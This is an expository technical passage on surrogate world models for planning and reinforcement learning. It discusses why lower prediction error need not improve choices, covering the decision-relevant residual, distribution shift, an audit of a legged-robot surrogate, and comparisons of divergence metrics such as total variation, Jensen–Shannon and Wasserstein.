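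The result for TwoRoom, a task in which an agent has to find its way through a doorway, is harder to explain by a small sample. The extra training cut the error by 93 percent, but success changed by only −0.7 points, with a 95 percent interval from −4.2 to +3.1. Success would have risen by about 13 points if it had improved with falling error at the same rate as in PushT's first epoch. However, the same percentage reduction in error may not mean the same thing in both tasks, and the interval is rough because there were only three training runs. In a third task, where a robot arm moves a cube, the success of the unchanged surrogate varied from 58 to 84 percent between evaluations, so a single comparison could easily show a large effect that doesn't exist. The study therefore rules out that a given reduction in one-step error always raises success by the same amount, but it can't rule out small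 benefits from better predictions.

### Errors shared by all candidates

One reason why better predictions may not help is that they may only reduce an error shared by all candidates, which, like the 5 points added to plans A, B and C, doesn't affect the choice. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, split the error in the predicted latent states accordingly. For each starting state, they computed the average error over all candidate action sequences and each candidate's deviation from it. If r̄ is the shared error and δₖ the deviation of candidate k, then

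mean squared error = |r̄|² + average of |δₖ|²

The experiments covered four kinds of surrogate on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 candidates per start. The shared error was the larger part of the prediction error in 14 of the 16 combinations of surrogate and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the deviations produced a better ranking and better top candidates than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more error in the predictions. In the other combinations, at least one of the comparisons was unclear.

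The size of the shared part of the error depends on the candidates. The candidates in this test came from the last round of a search, so they probably resembled one another. In a separate test with only four different action sequences per start, deviations from the shared part made up most of the error in 15 of 16 combinations.

A shared error in the predicted *state* doesn't always cancel, because the cost is the squared distance to the goal. Suppose the goal is at 0 and two candidates end at 1 and −2, with costs of 1 and 4. If the surrogate shifts both end points by +1, it predicts 2 and −1, with costs of 4 and 1, and the planner picks the wrong candidate. If the shift is only 0.1, the predicted costs are 1.21 and 3.61, and the planner picks the right one. Shifting the end points is equivalent to moving the goal the same distance in the opposite direction, so the shift matters when it is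 large compared with the candidates' distances from the goal. This may be why Min and colleagues found, in another experiment with a different surrogate, that correcting the shared error helped more on two tasks.

### The decision-relevant residual

*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, by Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), avoids this difficulty by working with costs instead of states. Adding a constant to all predicted costs, or multiplying them by a positive number, never changes which candidate looks best. Lu and colleagues therefore choose the constant b and the factor a that bring the predicted costs ĉₖ as close as possible to the true costs cₖ. The largest error that remains is the *decision-relevant residual*:

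DRR = smallest possible value of maxₖ |a·ĉₖ + b − cₖ|, with a > 0

Rescaling the predictions does not change the planner's choice, and no rescaled prediction is wrong by more than the DRR. Since regret is at most twice the largest value gap, the planner's regret is therefore at most 2 × DRR. If the best candidate is better than every other candidate by more than 2 × DRR, the planner is certain to pick it.

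The same calculation works for returns. For plans A, B and C, worth 10, 8 and 2, it gives the following results.

| Predictions for A, B, C | Largest value gap | Limit on regret from this gap | DRR | Limit on regret from DRR | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 13, 7 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 8, 11 | 9 | 18 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 7, 8, 2 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |

The DRR is correctly zero for the surrogate that adds 5 to every plan. For the one that overrates C, the limit equals the actual regret. But computing the DRR requires the true cost of every candidate, so it can be used to judge a surrogate afterward but not to certify a new plan.

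In their experiments, Lu and colleagues use an average version of the DRR that depends only on the correlation ρ between predicted and true costs. It equals √(1 − ρ²) if ρ is positive and 1 otherwise, so a correlation of 0.8 gives 0.6. This version is easier to work with but has no guarantee, because one large error hardly affects an average. In the earlier example, where one of the 1,000 candidates is worthless but overrated, it is only about 0.07, although the regret is the largest possible.

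### Equal gains in accuracy, unequal gains in choice

A better surrogate usually leads the search to different candidates, so it is hard to tell whether the surrogate also chooses better among them. To avoid this problem, Lu and colleagues used *fixed pools*. At each starting state, they stopped the planner at its final set of candidates, drew 128 of them and ran each one in the simulator to get its true outcome. Every surrogate then scored these same candidates. As a benchmark, they used the choice the planner would have made if it had known the true final latent states. They measured progress as the fraction of the gap between the original surrogate's choice and this benchmark that further training closed.

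Lu and colleagues gave two families of surrogates 1,500 more training updates on five tasks, using three training recipes. Only one task used both families, so there were 18 configurations. The latent prediction error fell in all 18, but the choices improved by very different amounts. For example, the error fell by 23 percent on the development pools both for the surrogate DINO-WM on PushT and for LeWorldModel on the cube task. With DINO-WM, the DRR fell by 19 percent, and training closed 57 percent of the gap on separate test pools. With LeWorldModel, the DRR fell by 3 percent, and training closed 8 percent of the gap, an improvement too small to distinguish from zero. On the development pools, training changed 80 percent of the choices in the cube task, but 13 percent got better, 16 percent got worse and the rest were ties.

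Across the 18 configurations, the reduction in DRR had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choice, compared with 0.61 for the reduction in squared error. Removing the shared constant from the cost errors without rescaling them gave a correlation of only 0.08, so harmless differences in scale can hide the errors that matter. DRR's advantage over squared error is uncertain because the 18 configurations come from only six pairs of surrogate and task. Lu and colleagues' preregistered measure, the share of candidate pairs that the surrogate ranks correctly, had a correlation of 0.73. The results for DRR, squared error and pair ranking indicate that error reduction is informative on average, and the two ranking-based measures probably predict the benefit better than squared error does.

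A low DRR doesn't guarantee a good physical result, because DRR compares latent costs. Min and colleagues found that in the cube task, even the latent costs of the true outcomes were almost unrelated to the cube's distance from its target, so better predictions can't make those costs a good measure of that distance.

### Choosing by consensus

If several surrogates make different errors about the same candidates, averaging their scores reduces the DRR without further training. Lu and colleagues call their version *Decision-Aligned Selection*. Three separately trained copies of the surrogate predict the cost of every candidate. The planner subtracts each copy's mean cost and divides by its standard deviation, which puts the copies on one scale without changing which candidate each copy ranks first. For each candidate, it then averages the three scores, adds their standard deviation as a penalty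 for disagreement, and picks the candidate with the lowest total. Averaging would shrink independent errors of equal size by a factor of √3, which weakens the optimizer's curse among nearly equal candidates.

On PushT with LeWorldModel, the success rate was 88.0 percent before the extra training, 89.6 percent with a single trained copy and 92.0 percent with the consensus rule. The consensus rule's gain over the single copy was 2.4 points, with a 95 percent interval of 0.4 to 4.5. Searching three times as many candidates with a single copy gave 89.3 percent, so the extra computing time alone does not explain the gain.

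This was a favourable case. Across the nine comparisons with LeWorldModel that Lu and colleagues preregistered, success rose by an average of 0.5 points, with improvements in six. On the fixed pools, the rule chose better than a single copy in 12 of 18 configurations. Averaging without the penalty did so in 16, although it reached only 90.8 percent success in full runs on PushT. Running three copies also takes about three times as long. In one task, the time for a planning call rose from 24 to 74 seconds.

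Averaging can't remove errors that all the copies share. Copies trained with the same recipe shared 72 to 100 percent of their errors about the best candidates. When Lu and colleagues combined one copy from each of the three recipes, the copies shared less of their error, and the gain was larger in all six pairs of surrogate and task. The median increase was 2.2 percent of the gap, but none of the six differences was statistically clear on its own.

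## Errors in states that the training data do not cover

Copies of a surrogate trained on the same data are likely to share errors about situations that the data don't contain. Training doesn't correct these errors, and held-out cases don't reveal them, because those cases usually come from the same source as the training data. A planner can still reach such situations, and its search will lead there if the surrogate overrates them.

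*Distribution shift* is the difference between the situations in the training data and those that the chosen policy reaches. In planning, the search itself causes much of this shift. Suppose that nearly all training runs for a carbon storage site used moderate injection rates. A planner seeking to store more gas will try higher rates, raising the pressure above the values common in the data. If the surrogate underestimates leaks at high pressure, these plans look better than they are and the planner picks one of them, whereas overestimated leaks lead it to avoid them. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) describes the same effect in control. Where data are scarce, a surrogate may greatly underestimate the cost, which draws the policy to those states. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trace the word "exploit" for this behaviour to at least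 1996.

### Weighting errors by visits

Held-out error is an average over the states in the data, but the value gap of a policy depends on the errors in the states that the policy visits, as Jiang's exact version of the simulation lemma shows. Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, prove a simple limit of this kind for runs of H steps. Let ε(s, a) be the share of probability that the surrogate misplaces after action a in state s, and let returns lie between 0 and R_max. Then

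|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ R_max · Σ (average of ε(sₜ, aₜ))

The sum covers the H steps, and the average covers runs of the policy in the simulator.

The proof compares a run of the policy in the simulator with a run in the surrogate, with the random draws matched so that the two runs stay together as often as possible. While both runs are in the same state s, they take the same action a and separate at that step with probability ε(s, a). The probability that they ever separate is at most the sum of these probabilities over all steps. Their returns are equal if they never separate and differ by at most R_max if they do.

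Suppose that 99 percent of the states in the storage site's data have ordinary pressure and 1 percent have high pressure. The surrogate misplaces 0.01 percent of the probability at ordinary pressure and 2 percent at high pressure, so its average error on held-out data is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 2, or about 0.03 percent. With 20 steps and returns of up to 100 points, the value gap of the policy that collected the data is at most 0.6 points. For a new policy that spends half its time at high pressure, the surrogate's average error is about 1 percent, which raises the limit on the value gap to 20 points. The table compares this surrogate with two improved versions.

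| Surrogate | Held-out error | Limit for the old policy | Limit for the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.030% | 0.6 | 20.1 |
| No error at ordinary pressure | 0.020% | 0.4 | 20.0 |
| Half the error at high pressure | 0.020% | 0.4 | 10.1 |

Both improvements lower the held-out error by a third, so they look the same in a test on held-out data. For the new policy, however, the first barely lowers the limit, while the second halves it.

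The proof also works when the planner counts visits in the surrogate, which does not require running the simulator. This count measures how often a policy enters poorly covered states, but not how large the errors there are. Like the simulation lemma, the limit gives no useful number for deterministic surrogates of continuous processes.

Ahmed and Khalil's own surrogate is a language model that simulates the workers, shops and traffic of Cairo for an AI agent that has to get desk lamps built. Its facts come from one real attempt, and plausible ranges fill the gaps. In the final trials with the agent GPT-6.1 Sol, 67 percent of the log entries that mentioned any business included only businesses from the real attempt, or 75 percent when the agent had a page of advice. Another agent, Claude Opus 5.5, dealt with invented businesses more often, so its scores depend more on guesses. Ahmed and Khalil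 did not measure the surrogate's errors, but they expect that training an agent in it would require new real attempts as the agent's behaviour changed.

### Low test error and high regret

Ross and Bagnell connect regret to the average error on the training data. Let C(π) be the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often a policy π visits them and how often they occur in the data. For the new policy at the storage site, C is 50/1 = 50. If rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and the search is thorough, then

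regret ≤ ½ [C(π̂) + C(π*)] · γ/(1−γ)² · ε̄_T

Here ε̄_T is twice the average share of misplaced probability in the data. If both policies visit states exactly as often as the data do, both ratios are 1, and the formula reduces to the older simulation lemma for a chosen policy, with the average error in place of the maximum. With γ = 0.9 and an average of 0.03 percent misplaced, regret is at most 0.05 points out of 10. If the ratio for the chosen policy is 50 and the other ratio stays at 1, the limit rises to 1.4 points.

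Ross and Bagnell construct examples in which regret reaches this limit. They consider C(π*) unavoidable, because no method can be expected to match a policy that mostly visits states with hardly any data. The main drawback of training once on fixed data is C(π̂), which is unknown before the search and can become large because of the surrogate's own errors.

The theorem also guarantees low regret when the test error is small enough and the data contain every combination of state and action, because both ratios are then finite. For example, with 20 states and 2 actions, if all 40 combinations are equally common in the data, no ratio can exceed 40. But the larger the ratio, the smaller the error has to be, and if the data omit some states, the ratio can be infinite. A surrogate can then have zero test error and still be wrong about every omitted state, and a policy that visits those states can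 be far worse than the one that collected the data.

Learned reward functions can have the same problem even when the transitions are right. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a learned reward can match the true one in the states that a base policy visits and be wrong by any amount in other states. They studied flawed rewards, some learned and some written by hand, in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the training of a language model. In all four, optimising a flawed reward that met their correlation test gave a lower true reward than the base policy did.

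For rewards learned from human preferences, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) bounds the loss of accuracy by the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average ratio over the new policy's choices. This bound is less pessimistic than one based on the largest ratio. In the storage example, the average is about 25, half the maximum.

The source of the training data can determine whether a controller works. Ross and Bagnell trained surrogates of a simulated helicopter on three kinds of data: states scattered around the desired flight path, flights by an expert controller, and expert flights with random disturbances. When the training data stayed fixed, only one of the three sources led to good control in each of two hovering tasks. When the surrogates were retrained on states reached by the policies planned with them, all three sources led to good control.

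A planner that searches in rounds can move towards action sequences unlike those in the training data, even if its first candidates resemble them. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) trains a surrogate so that these first candidates do resemble sequences in the data. It proves that the surrogate's error on them is at most the training error plus a penalty for any remaining mismatch between the candidates and the data. The guarantee no longer applies directly once the planner shifts its search towards the best candidates.

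In tests on the platform *stable-worldmodel* (2026), five methods learned the block-pushing task PushT from the same expert data. Four of them succeeded in 75 to 94 percent of runs, but TD-MPC2, which normally collects new data as it learns, succeeded in only 12 percent. The platform's developers suspect that it chose actions unlike those in the data and that the surrogate predicted their effects wrongly. States can also become unfamiliar without the planner seeking out unusual actions. In a separate test, changing the background colour cut LeWorldModel's success rate from 51 to 6 percent. Prediction error rose as the states became less familiar, but the errors in successful and failed runs largely overlapped, so the average error over a run was a poor predictor of failure.

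### An audit of a surrogate for a walking robot

ANYmal D is a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. Its surrogate, the Robotic World Model, is a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from the last 32 states and joint commands. Each state is 45 numbers that describe the motion of the body and joints, and one second of motion takes 50 predictions. The developers published a trained copy of the network and a recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking. Singh (2026) rebuilt the network in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, confirmed that it matched the original exactly, and tested how well policies trained on such surrogates walk.

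The recording consists of ten episodes in which the robot trots on flat ground with a single gait. It includes about twenty different velocity commands and no falls. The simulator that produced it needs a graphics processor, which Singh did not have, so Singh built a second physics model of the robot to serve as the simulator for testing policies. The developers' policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in this second model, so the robot can walk in it.

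Singh trained new surrogates on the recording using either *teacher forcing*, where the surrogate predicts every step from the recorded state before it, or *rollout training*, where the surrogate's own predictions are fed back to it for eight steps. Singh held out each episode once and compared the errors.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 24 | 100 | 368 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with teacher forcing, relative to rollout training | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

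Compared with rollout training, teacher forcing had a 10 percent smaller error one step ahead but five times the error after 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds. Rollout training had the smaller error at 368 steps in all ten episodes. Teacher forcing's one-step advantage is less certain because it appeared in only six. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a similar case in the TwoRoom task, where the surrogate with the smallest one-step error was the worst of three for reaching distant goals.

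The reversal is a result of distribution shift. In a rollout, the surrogate soon receives its own predicted states, which differ slightly from recorded ones, and teacher forcing never trains it on such states. Singh measured how fast a small difference between two rollouts grows. At the measured average rates, over 7.4 seconds it would grow about 90-fold in surrogates trained to predict one step and shrink to about 4 percent of its initial size in those trained on eight-step rollouts. Small differences also grow in the published copy, yet its errors are low, perhaps because it was trained on far more data.

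A surrogate could produce good rollouts along recorded commands and still be unsuitable for planning. Policies trained in three of the rebuilt surrogates fell in every episode, while one trained in the published copy fell in 10 percent. Yet the predicted returns were higher for the three policies that always fell, at 3.8 to 5.1, than for the policy trained in the published copy, at 2.1. These returns aren't fully comparable, because the published copy subtracted a penalty for uncertainty and the rebuilt surrogates did not.

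The failed policies had moved outside the training data, with predicted states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from it than those of the developers' policy. The ratio was 1.9 for the policy from the published copy. The rebuilt surrogates, whose training data contained no falls, also predicted falls in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes for policies that fell every time in the physics model. Failing to predict falls can't be the whole difference between the rebuilt surrogates and the published copy, however, because the published copy also predicted none of the eight falls of its own policy that Singh checked.

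Singh generated 6 million steps in the physics model, about a fifth of them with heavy noise or random motion, and trained new surrogates from scratch, but this did not solve the problem. A surrogate given all these data made more accurate one-step predictions than the published copy, but the policy trained in it learned to end each predicted episode immediately, because the uncertainty penalty outweighed any reward for walking. The test is weak evidence of what 6 million steps could achieve, because Singh later found that these surrogates scaled the state variables badly and had been trained on at most a fifth of the data.

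### Better predictions and worse policies

Singh then fine-tuned the published copy by briefly continuing its training on data from the physics model. This should have made it more accurate in the later tests. Singh tested 18 fine-tuned copies by training two or three policies in each. The walking score measures how closely a policy follows the commanded speed and turning rate, and every step after a fall counts as zero. The developers' policy scores 0.94, standing still scores 0.07, and two policies trained in the unchanged surrogate scored 0.61 and 0.57. A copy fails if at least two of its policies score below 0.15.

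All 18 copies predicted the physics model more accurately than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them failed. The table shows the average walking scores for four of the six training runs.

| Fine-tuning data | Learning rate | Walking score by number of fine-tuning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Walking only | Original | 0.61 after 5, 0.09 after 20, 0.05 after 80 |
| Mixed | Original | 0.11 after 5, 0.04 after 20, 0.08 after 80 |
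| Walking only | One tenth | 0.31 after 80, 0.09 after 160, 0.05 after 320 |
| Mixed | One tenth | 0.30 after 80, 0.12 after 160, 0.10 after 320 |

The improvement in accuracy was mostly limited to short predictions. Only 2 of the 18 copies had a lower error than the original at 100 steps, and only 2 did at 368 steps. The three surrogates with the lowest one-step error had an average walking score of about 0.07, while the three with the highest scores averaged 0.60.

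The published surrogate also estimates its own uncertainty. Five output layers predict the next state separately, and their disagreement lowers the reward during policy training. Along the recorded walks, the disagreement was generally larger where the errors were larger, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but it was far too small. If the errors are normal, one standard deviation should cover 68 percent of outcomes, whereas the disagreement covered 4.6 percent. To reach 68 percent, Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368. Because this factor grows during the rollout, no single penalty weight can correct it.

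The disagreement is too small partly because the five predictors share 89 percent of their parameters and therefore many of their errors. They also receive the average of their predictions as the next input, which keeps their rollouts from drifting apart. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33 percent. These figures come from a recording of ordinary walking that may have been part of the surrogate's training data, so they don't show whether disagreement also ranks errors correctly in the unfamiliar states that failed policies reach.

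Singh does not know why more accurate surrogates gave worse policies, but suggests three reasons. First, policy training favours behaviour that the surrogate overrates, and errors on recorded walks don't measure the surrogate's accuracy on that behaviour. Second, a policy can't learn to avoid falls from a surrogate whose training data contain none. Third, the uncertainty penalty on walking may have been too large. While the developers' policy walked, disagreement stayed at its original level in the copies fine-tuned for five steps on walking data but rose in all the others.

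The evidence for distribution shift is strongest for the rebuilt surrogates, where Singh measured how far the policies strayed. The evidence for the 18 copies is indirect. If a lack of varied data were the whole explanation, mixed data should have helped, but the copies trained on it failed at least as early as those trained on walking alone. The penalty explanation fits the order of the copies better, although Singh did not test it by changing the penalty. Fine-tuning that moved a copy further from the original could also have caused both the disagreement and the poor walking.

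The audit covers one robot and one gait, with a home-built physics model and no hardware. Singh trained the policies in the published surrogate and its copies for only 500 updates, and even the two later policies from the unchanged surrogate fell in about a third of episodes. All 18 copies come from the same surrogate, and Singh chose many of them near the point where policies stopped walking. The share of 13 in 18 is therefore not a failure rate to expect elsewhere. The audit shows that one surrogate can predict good walking more accurately than another over short ranges and still produce much worse policies.

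### Training on the policy's own states

One remedy is to collect data in the states the policy visits, but this can make the surrogate less accurate in other states. In *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Bénard convection*, Plotzki and Peitz (2026) studied a fluid between a hot plate below and a cold plate above. Rising and sinking fluid forms rotating cells that carry heat upwards. The policy controls twelve heaters in the bottom plate to keep the *Nusselt number* low, which is the total heat transport divided by the transport from conduction alone. Good policies merge the initial four cells into two, which random heating rarely does.

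Plotzki and Peitz trained one surrogate on 3,300 simulator runs with random heating, and another on runs controlled by a policy that was learning alongside it. They tested the resulting policies in the simulator.

| Where the policy trained | Nusselt number | Policy training time |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 4.00 | – |
| Surrogate with random data | 3.31 | 6 minutes |
| Surrogate with the policy's data | 2.97 | 17 minutes |
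| Simulator | 2.74 | 4 hours 11 minutes |

The surrogate trained with random data gave 55 percent of the reduction that training in the simulator achieved, and the one trained with the policy's data gave 82 percent. The short training times do not include the simulator runs that produced the data. The random runs alone took 1.32 million simulator steps, more than three times the 400,000 used to train a policy directly.

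The surrogate trained with the policy's data learned to predict two-cell flow, which the other surrogate could not, but it was less accurate for the initial four-cell flow, where it predicted too much chaotic motion when the heaters were idle. Plotzki and Peitz suggest that it had adapted too closely to the actions of a trained policy. Their evidence is a visual comparison of predicted flows, without error figures for each region, but the training results are consistent with their explanation. The policy trained on this surrogate improved more slowly at first and outperformed the other policy only after about 350,000 steps. The other policy had stopped improving after 200,000.

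The weights in the visit-weighted bound change as a policy improves. An early policy spends nearly all its time in four-cell flow, and a later one spends more time in two-cell flow. Because even the best policy has to start with four cells, the surrogate has to be accurate along the whole route, including states that a good policy soon leaves. When Plotzki and Peitz started policy training in a surrogate and finished it in the simulator, the choice of surrogate hardly affected the final Nusselt number, which was 2.73 with a surrogate trained on random data and 2.75 with one trained on the policy's data. Total policy training took 3 hours 6 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes, respectively.

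## Divergence metrics on distributions of outcomes

The value gap, regret and disappointment all compare averages, so they can miss large differences between individual runs. Two storage plans can have the same expected return even though one leaks badly in a few runs and the other never leaks. Many studies therefore compare whole outcome distributions and report a *divergence*, a number that measures how different two distributions are. To interpret a divergence, a reader has to know which two distributions it compares and which kinds of difference affect it.

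### Three comparisons

Studies of surrogates use divergences for three comparisons, which answer different questions.

| Distributions compared | Difference between their averages |
|---|---|
| One fixed policy, in the surrogate and in the simulator | Value gap |
| The chosen policy, as promised by the surrogate and as delivered in the simulator | Disappointment |
| Policies planned on two surrogates, both run in the simulator | Difference in regret |

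Running a fixed policy in both the simulator and the surrogate shows how well the surrogate predicts that policy's outcomes. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators*, do this for an epidemic that spreads between neighbours on a grid, where the policies are interventions such as a lockdown. They compute the divergence between the simulator's and the surrogate's infection counts for each intervention, then average over the interventions that a policymaker might consider. They warn that the error for one intervention can be large even when the average is low. Since a divergence is never negative, an average of 0.01 guarantees only that at most a tenth of the interventions have a divergence of 0.1 or more.

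In one experiment, one surrogate was trained only on runs without lockdowns, and a second with the same design was trained on runs with and without them. On runs without lockdowns, the first surrogate's mean squared error was about 30 percent smaller than the second's. On a test set that included lockdowns, it was 5.5 times as large as the second's. In one example, the first surrogate predicted that a lockdown would temporarily raise infections, while in the simulator the lockdown reduced them. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* suggests reporting the largest value gap over a set of held-out policies alongside any divergence, which would reveal such an error if the set included the policy that produced it.

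Similar totals can also come from different distributions. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) tested a simulated self-driving car with a slow object detector and with a fast surrogate for it. The car hit other vehicles 60 times with the detector and 63 times with the surrogate, but the median time between collisions was 41 seconds with the detector and 63 seconds with the surrogate.

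The same calculation can compare the predicted and actual outcomes of the chosen policy, but the search may have selected a policy whose performance the surrogate overestimates. A low divergence for randomly picked policies is therefore no evidence of a low divergence for the chosen one.

When two surrogates lead to two plans and the simulator runs both, the two distributions contain only simulated outcomes, not the surrogates' predictions. Wang and colleagues compare returns from carbon storage plans this way. The comparison measures how the surrogates affect the decision, which can be quite different from how accurate they are about the chosen plans. For example, among the surrogates for plans A, B and C, the one that adds 5 to every prediction has a larger disappointment than the one that only underrates A, but it picks a better plan.

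None of these comparisons depends on which run produced which outcome. If the western well leaks in 40 percent of the possible geologies, a surrogate could predict leaks in a completely different 40 percent and still have the right distribution of returns. Comparing the models run by run avoids this problem. *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sampled 1,000 emission paths that policies had visited during training and replayed them in both a climate simulator and its surrogate. It measured the temperature error along each path and checked whether the paths' returns had the same order in both models.

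### Definitions of the four divergences

Let P and Q be two distributions that give outcome x the probabilities p(x) and q(x). The *total variation distance* (TV) is

TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

TV is the share of misplaced probability that appears in the simulation lemma. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event, such as "more than 1 megatonne leaks". TV ranges from 0 to 1 and has no unit. Some authors leave out the factor of ½, which doubles every value.

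The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, over outcomes drawn from P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]

KL divergence is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One bit is about 0.693 nats. KL is not symmetric, so KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) usually differ. KL(P‖Q) has no upper limit, and it is infinite if P can produce an outcome that has zero probability under Q.

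KL is convenient for training because it requires only samples from the simulator. Dyer and colleagues' surrogates have an explicit formula for q, so the average of −ln q(x) over simulator runs is easy to compute. This average differs from KL(P‖Q) by a term that depends only on the simulator, so minimising one also minimises the other.

The *Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence* avoids infinite values by comparing both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

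JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Since m(x) is at least half of p(x), the ratio p(x)/m(x) is at most 2, and the same holds for q(x)/m(x). JS is therefore at most ln 2, which is 0.693 nats or 1 bit, and it reaches this maximum when the two distributions have no outcomes in common. Wang and colleagues report a value of 42.25 for their returns, which can't be a JS divergence in either unit.

*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) explains JS with a coin toss. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an outcome comes from P or from Q. JS is the average amount by which seeing the outcome reduces an observer's uncertainty about the toss. That uncertainty starts at 1 bit, so JS is at most 1 bit. Some papers report the square root of JS, which is at most 0.83 with natural logarithms.

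The *Wasserstein-1 distance* (W) is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn P into Q. For a single number such as the return, it equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions F and G, which give the probability of an outcome no larger than x:

W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

W has the unit of the outcome, such as megatonnes or points, and can be as large as the range of possible outcomes.

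The surrogate gives the western well a 0.3 probability of leaking, instead of the simulator's 0.4. The total variation distance between the two outcome distributions is 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.023 nats from simulator to surrogate and 0.022 nats in the other direction, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.0055 nats. The Wasserstein distance is 0.81 points, the same size as the value gap.

TV, KL and JS depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on how far apart the outcomes are. All three would stay the same if a leak cost a thousand times as much. TV also doesn't depend on how the misplaced probability is spread across outcomes. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives an example of two distributions over ten outcomes that both have a TV of 0.5 from the uniform distribution. One puts a probability of 0.6 on a single outcome and 0.1 on each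 of four others, while the other puts 0.2 on each of five. Their KL divergences from the uniform distribution are 1.08 and 0.69 nats, respectively.

### A small loss and a rare disaster

Suppose one plan always returns 100 points, a second always returns 99, and a third returns 100 with probability 0.99 and −10,000 with probability 0.01. The table compares the second and third plans with the first.

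| | Always 99 | 1% chance of −10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 0.01 |
| KL from the first plan to this one | infinite | 0.010 |
| KL from this plan to the first | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon, in nats | 0.693 | 0.0035 |
| Wasserstein, in points | 1 | 101 |
| Expected return | 99 | −1 |

The plan that loses a single point has the maximum JS, because 99 and 100 are different outcomes and a single run is enough to distinguish it from the first plan. The plan with the rare disaster has a JS about 200 times smaller, because 99 percent of its runs have the same outcome as the first plan's. For a company that cares about expected return, JS and TV rank these two plans in the wrong order, while the Wasserstein distance ranks them correctly.

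The JS divergence between the first plan and the risky plan is the mean of their KL divergences to M, the average of their two distributions. M gives 100 a probability of 0.995 and −10,000 a probability of 0.005. The KL divergence from the first plan to M is ln(1/0.995) = 0.0050, and from the risky plan to M it is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.995) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.005) = 0.0019, so JS is about 0.0035. None of these numbers would change if the disaster scored −10 million points instead of −10,000.

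### Limits on the difference in expected return

The Wasserstein distance limits the difference in expected return directly. Pair each run from P with a run from Q. The difference between the two averages is the average difference within pairs, and its size is at most the average distance within pairs. This holds for every way of pairing the runs, including the one with the smallest average distance, which is W. Therefore

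|average of P − average of Q| ≤ W

The two sides are equal if all the runs that move do so in the same direction, as in both columns of the table. They can also be far apart. For example, W is 100 between a plan that returns 0 or 200 with equal probability and a plan that always returns 100, although both average 100.

For TV, pair as many runs as possible with runs that have the same outcome. Gibbs and Su list this as an equivalent definition of TV, which is the share of runs that remain without an equal partner. Each of the remaining pairs can differ by at most the range R between the largest and smallest possible returns, so

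|average of P − average of Q| ≤ W ≤ R × TV

For the plan with the rare disaster, R is 10,100 and TV is 0.01, which gives the exact difference of 101.

JS limits TV through *Pinsker's inequality*, KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2 TV². Corander, Remes and Koski (2021), in *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions*, apply it to the two KL terms inside JS. The average distribution M lies halfway between P and Q, so its total variation distance from each is TV/2. Each KL term is then at least 2(TV/2)² = TV²/2, and so is their average, JS. Rearranging gives

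TV ≤ √(2·JS)

and the difference in expected return is at most R·√(2·JS), with JS in nats.

This limit is usually too loose to be useful. For the risky plan, it allows a difference of 10,100 × √(2 × 0.0035), or about 840 points, more than eight times the actual 101. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 1 point over the same range would require a JS below 5 × 10⁻⁹. For the plan that always returns 99, the upper bound on TV is √(2 × 0.693), or 1.18, which is uninformative because TV can't exceed 1.

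If returns are unbounded, R is infinite and a small TV or JS does not limit how far apart the averages can be. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives an example in which the outcome is n with probability 1/n and otherwise 0. As n grows, the TV between this distribution and one that always gives 0 shrinks towards zero, but the difference in their averages and the Wasserstein distance between them both stay at 1. In a second example, the probability density on the interval from 0 to 1 is a wave with n peaks. As n grows, its Wasserstein distance from the uniform distribution shrinks towards zero because probability only has to move from each peak to the nearest trough, while TV stays at 0.32.

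In the other direction, Corander and colleagues give a bound equivalent to JS ≤ 0.693 × TV. A small TV therefore guarantees a small JS, so reporting both adds little. Reporting JS with the Wasserstein distance is more informative, because the two can disagree strongly, as they do in the table.

### From trajectories to returns

Modelers can also compare the distributions of whole trajectories, the sequences of states and actions in a run. For a given policy, the divergence between trajectory distributions is an upper bound on the divergence between return distributions. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, which Luccioli (2025), in *Information theory in Lean*, describes as the rule that processing the data from two distributions cannot make them easier to distinguish.

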